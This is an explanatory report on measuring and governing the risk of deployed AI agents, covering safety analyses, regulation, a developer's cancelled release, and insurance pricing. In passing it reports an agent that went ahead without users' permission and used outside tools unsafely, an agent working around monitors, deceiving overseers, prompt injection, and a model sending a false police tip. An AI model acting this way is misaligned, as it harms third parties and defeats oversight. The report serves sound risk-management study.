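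In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that an order to stop the agent could come too late even if no part of the system broke down. The warning might sit in a queue before it reached the people in charge, or they might recognise the danger but be delayed by a slow approval procedure.

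Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. One of them, STECA, treats companies' published safety policies as design documents and looks for gaps, and it turned up about 50 items. The policies described monitoring and enforcement in some detail, and most of the items on those topics concerned whether the controls are fast or thorough enough. The policies were much vaguer about who is responsible for what. They named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it, and they included a power to pause an agent without assigning it to anyone. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone with these powers and not say so.

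The other method, FRAM, is used to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident. At the imagined company, the same group sets the agent's permissions, the rules for reviewing code and the thresholds for alarms. Under pressure to work faster, it might grant exceptions and switch off alarms that rarely detect anything, while the agent produces more code than the reviewers can read carefully. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at the same time, so multiplying 10% by 20% to get 2% gives the wrong answer.

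Using FRAM also showed how checks can lose their independence. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the code matches the explanation. If the agent writes many of the company's tests, its own habits gradually become the standard for judging its later work.

Public information was enough to draw the controls and find plausible hazards. But FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They couldn't tell whether safeguards at any real company are drifting, or how far. They declined to rank the hazards because estimates of likelihood and severity without operating data "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its monitors.

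### Why decisions still need magnitudes

Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons for not calculating the probability of loss of control. There is no established way to divide the paths to it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. These are good reasons when assessing the risk of a catastrophe at an AI company, but they are weaker for an agent that orders boxes, because its operator can log every step and count what went wrong.

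A list of hazards also doesn't settle which to fix first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established safety standards require a level of risk that combines severity with likelihood, expressed in either words or numbers. Reid and colleagues explain that the same failure can deserve different treatment in two places, because an operator may reasonably accept a higher failure rate with fewer controls where the potential harm is minor. The operator needs at least a rough idea of both severity and likelihood to tell which case it is in.

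The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fillingham co-wrote both loss-of-control studies, as well as the workshop paper that calls for quantitative models. Carlucci and colleagues describe the hazards they identify as candidates for someone with inside data to rank. STPA can add hazards to the risk table that a list of failures would miss, and the operator can then estimate the size of each.

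The bakery could do this for the double order. Suppose its records show that managers phoned in ten box orders last year, and that the agent prepared box orders on 50 of the 250 working days. If the two were unrelated, about 10 × 50/250 = 2 phone orders a year would fall on the same day as one from the agent. But managers and the agent both order when boxes run low, so the true number could be as high as ten. At €4,000 each, the loss would be between €8,000 and €40,000 a year. The range is wide because nobody has measured the correlation, but either figure would justify spending €1,000 on a stock system that updates immediately.

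## How are the estimates used to decide whether an agent may be deployed?

The bakery's estimate of its losses from double orders could be wrong by a factor of five and still justify buying a €1,000 stock system. Deciding whether to run the agent at all is harder because it requires a limit on acceptable risk, someone with the authority to apply it, and a rule for what to do when the estimate is uncertain.

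Suppose that the chain's board will accept €2,000 a year in expected harm to third parties. The purchasing agent's expected loss was €1,200, so it passes. But that figure assumes one leak of the customers' invoices in 1,000 years, and the assessor is confident only that leaks happen no more often than once in 200 years. At that rate:

expected loss = €400 + €400 + €400,000/200 = €2,800 a year

The same agent now fails. The board therefore has to decide in advance whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the cautious one, and who switches the agent off if a new estimate exceeds the limit.

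For drones in Europe, regulators have set a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and an aviation authority decides whether a risky flight may go ahead. AI developers and operators, by contrast, mostly write and apply their own limits.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the Code's chapter on systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

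Under Measure 3.3, a developer has to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", based on written scenarios of how the harm could happen. Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as ranges in percentages and euros or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on what it is.

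The developer also chooses the limit. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin, for instance because tests may have missed some of the model's abilities or people may get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the risk is still too high, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

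Tiers based on capability make sense for catastrophes that have never happened, because assigning a tier doesn't require estimating a catastrophe's probability. They are less useful for ordinary deployments, where the same model can be harmless with one set of permissions and dangerous with another. The Code covers models, not the systems other companies build on them. Developers should consider the software a model is likely to run in and must monitor their own products after release, but the bakery has no duties under the Code.

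California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does contain numbers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done one of the following:

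- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law uses these numbers to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it sets no limit on how probable one may be. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and follow their own published framework. The law provides no systematic way to check that they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

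SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the known facts, an agent's breach of a portal like Medicare's would probably not count, and the bakery's unwanted boxes certainly wouldn't.

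The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are more relevant to the bakery's problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition of a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify even if it hurts no one.

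NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to assess the risk before each training run, evaluation or deployment, although one assessment can cover several. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, so the leaders decide how much risk is acceptable. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, though operators of deployed agents may use them too. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so a printer that sued the bakery might cite them even though the bakery didn't have to follow them.

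None of these three texts sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm or imposes a binding duty on an ordinary business that runs an agent.

A separate document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, does address such businesses. CISA, the NSA and agencies in four allied countries published it in May 2026. TinyFish quotes it as saying that organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This rule addresses uncertainty without requiring a numerical estimate. For the bakery, it would mean favouring suppliers that let customers cancel an order until the next morning, even if they charge slightly more.

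MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a new part of its general incident guidance that would cover malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems.

### How a developer decides on a release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had not met the standard for staying within scope and authorisation, or for clearly telling users what work it had done (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

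The fullest account is a Greek article, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which recounts Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. It reports that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

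The model had improved in one respect. It was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it meets obstacles. In Bouke's step-by-step model, one reason for this trade-off is that an agent that seldom gives up has more chances to overstep. The trade-off would be milder for an agent that gave up only on impossible tasks.

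OpenAI had a standard and the authority to apply it, and it gave up a launch because the model fell short. But the public accounts give no figures for the standard or the shortfall. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Jain as saying the company's bar for safety and alignment is extremely high. An outsider can't tell from this whether the model overstepped in 1% of runs or 20%, or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

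Comparing a new model with the previous one is easier than estimating its risk in absolute terms, because the developer can run both on the same tests. But a deployment limit based on that comparison does little to protect third parties. If each new model oversteps at the same rate per run as the last but customers run it twice as much, the expected number of out-of-scope effects doubles.

In November 2026 OpenAI also described its use of safety cases and reviews. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may include a probability of failure, but it can also rest on claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that its containment would hold. A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, unlike a general assurance of high standards.

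### How insurers price an agent

An insurer has to express its estimate of the risk as a price. Trout and colleagues base that price on the expected loss, the features of the system, the customer's sector and the risk of accumulation. Agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide to the expected loss, so Trout and colleagues recommend using scores from performance tests instead. The insurer would then adjust the rate for the agent's design and safeguards, so the bakery should pay less if its agent needs approval for every order. A hospital should probably pay more than the bakery for the same agent.

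Xu and colleagues put the price into a formula:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × mean of the worst 5% of losses

The insurer chooses θ to cover costs and profit, and λ to cover the risk of very large claims. Suppose that the bakery is liable for every loss in its list of scenarios. Its expected loss is €1,200 a year, and the mean of its worst 5% of years is:

(0.001 × €400,000 + 0.049 × €8,000) / 0.05 = €15,840

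With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the premium is €1,440 + €4,752 = €6,192, and about three-quarters of that covers the bad years. The bakery may well decide that the agent isn't worth the premium, or that removing the customers' invoices from the agent's mailbox is cheaper than insuring them.

The insurer doesn't promise to pay for everything that goes wrong. Xu and colleagues calculate the expected claim as follows:

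expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount for how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, ρ is the share that the customer keeps, and S is the size of the loss. D is the deductible, which the customer pays first, and C is the most that the insurer will pay. If a run has a 1% chance of a €10,000 loss, with v = 0.8, ρ = 0.1, D = €1,000 and C = €5,000, then:

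expected claim = 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × €5,000 = €36

The expected harm is €100, so €64 of it stays with the bakery, or with the printer if the bakery can't pay.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer should price "episodes" rather than models, because the same model might only read documents for one customer and move money for another. An episode is a particular customer's agent doing a particular task, with a log of what it did. Fixed rules turn each log into an estimated loss. The researchers tested this on 25,000 simulated episodes and on 1,000 real runs by coding agents, which they assigned to four types of customer.

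In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per episode. Using the logs reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would eventually leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

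To check that the method had not merely memorised the types of customer, the researchers set prices for each type using only data from the other three:

| Type of customer left out | Real runs | Average error, flat price | Average error, price from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |
| Read-only | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |

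These errors make the estimates look more accurate than they are. No settled claims were available, so the "true" loss in each case also comes from the researchers' rules, which use the same logs. A price based on the logs was therefore bound to come closer to that loss than one that ignored them. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced, but this supports the labelling more than the dollar amounts, which come from scenarios and public incidents. Xu and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing policies but not for setting final rates.

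More accurate prices did not reduce the largest losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. The losses fell when someone reviewed risky actions before the agent took them. Using the logs to choose which runs to review worked as well as using a panel of AI reviewers, and required a review in 18.8% of runs instead of 51.3%. Accurate prices also did not keep the insurer solvent. At λ = 1, charging for the worst cases raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

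The study also gives the rule that an action should be reviewed if the expected saving in claims is larger than the cost of the review. If an order for €4,000 has a 2% chance of being a mistake, a review that would catch it saves €80 on average, so a €5 check is worthwhile. But the rule counts only claims that the insurer would pay. If the policy excludes such orders, the saving is zero and the insurer has no reason to ask for the check, even though a mistaken order would cost the printer just as much.

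The method works only if an agent's past runs resemble its future ones, so the agent must have a defined role with fixed kinds of task and limited permissions. The purchasing agent could qualify, but a general-purpose assistant with free access to someone's accounts would not.

### What insurers leave out

Most agent risk today falls under insurance policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they haven't charged for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the results don't contradict each other, but the underwriters seem optimistic.

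Insurers have begun to respond with exclusions. Leung and colleagues describe an addition to general liability policies, from the insurance data company Verisk, that removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Some other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures, but Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions of these policies, and the actual contracts may cover less. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers explicitly cover agents but exclude failures at the companies that supply the models, because of the accumulation risk.

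Leung and colleagues say that an agent with the "lethal trifecta" needs controls before insurance coverage. The term comes from the programmer Simon Willison and describes a system that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. Such a system can leak the data through prompt injection. The purchasing agent has all three features, since it can see invoices, read suppliers' websites and send email. It seems to need controls first even if its operator has no insurance.

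### The dispute over numerical limits

The best argument for a numerical limit is that other people can check it. If the bakery says that it expects one leak in 1,000 years, rather than just calling its agent "low risk", a supplier can ask where the figure comes from and compare it with other companies' records. Jackson and colleagues say that, without standard methods, regulators have to work with verbal descriptions and competing approaches. Verbal scenarios also make it hard to decide which safeguard to buy first or where to set a threshold.

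Opponents reply that a number can look more certain than it is. That was one reason why Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their hazards. A limit also gives the assessor a reason to choose favourable assumptions. Suppose that the bakery's board lowers its limit to €1,000 a year and applies it to the best estimate. The agent fails at €1,200, but the assessor can get it through by assuming a leak once in 2,000 years instead of once in 1,000:

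expected loss = €400 + €400 + €400,000/2,000 = €1,000 a year

Nobody could prove the new assumption wrong. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a leak to show with 95% confidence that even the old figure wasn't too optimistic. Drone regulation has a milder version of this problem. EASA admits it has no data to support one of its main assumptions about technical failures.

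But an assessor who wants the agent to pass can just as easily change "unlikely" to "very unlikely", and nobody outside would notice. The change from 1,000 to 2,000 is at least visible to anyone who can see the calculation. Having someone other than the operator check the assumptions is a better remedy than replacing numbers with words. Jackson and colleagues also want quantitative models to be combined with independent evaluation and with disclosure at several levels of detail.

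The choice also depends on what the operator can measure. The bakery could set a limit of, say, 1% on the share of runs with an out-of-scope effect, because it can calculate this rate from its logs. The rate is 3.1%, so the agent would fail. A prepaid card with €6,000 on it limits spending on that card without anyone estimating a probability. The probability of the leak is a guess and the harm is permanent, so the bakery would do better to remove the agent's access to the invoices than to argue about whether the figure is 1,000 or 2,000 years.

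Some risks may not belong in such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues compare proposals for "red lines" in AI with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit certain risks instead of managing them. Red lines avoid false precision about probability, but someone still has to decide whether a given system has crossed one.

### Who bears the risk and who has a say

The bakery saves a buyer's time, while the printer may end up with 20,000 boxes that nobody will pay for. A limit on total expected loss doesn't address whether that is fair, since the €400 a year expected from unapproved orders could all fall on one small print shop. US launch rules limit the risk to each member of the public as well as the total risk, and the bakery's board could similarly cap the expected loss to any one supplier.

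Compensation isn't assured either. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often refuse liability for their customers' consequential losses, which follow indirectly from a failure. If the insurer has also excluded AI, the printer can recover only what the bakery is liable for and able to pay.

Third parties have little influence before an agent is deployed. The EU Code lists community consultations as one way a developer might gather information. The developer also has to describe whether outside input affects its decision to proceed, but it may answer that it does not. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymised.

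The US agencies' practices include telling the parties whose systems an agent has compromised, but this helps them only after the compromise. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that the agencies' document is not written for those parties. By the author's count, there have probably been more than 80 incidents during training and evaluation, about half of which reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

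A print shop that knows about agents can at least phone the bakery to confirm an order, but the customers whose invoices are in the mailbox can't do anything similar and probably don't know the agent exists.
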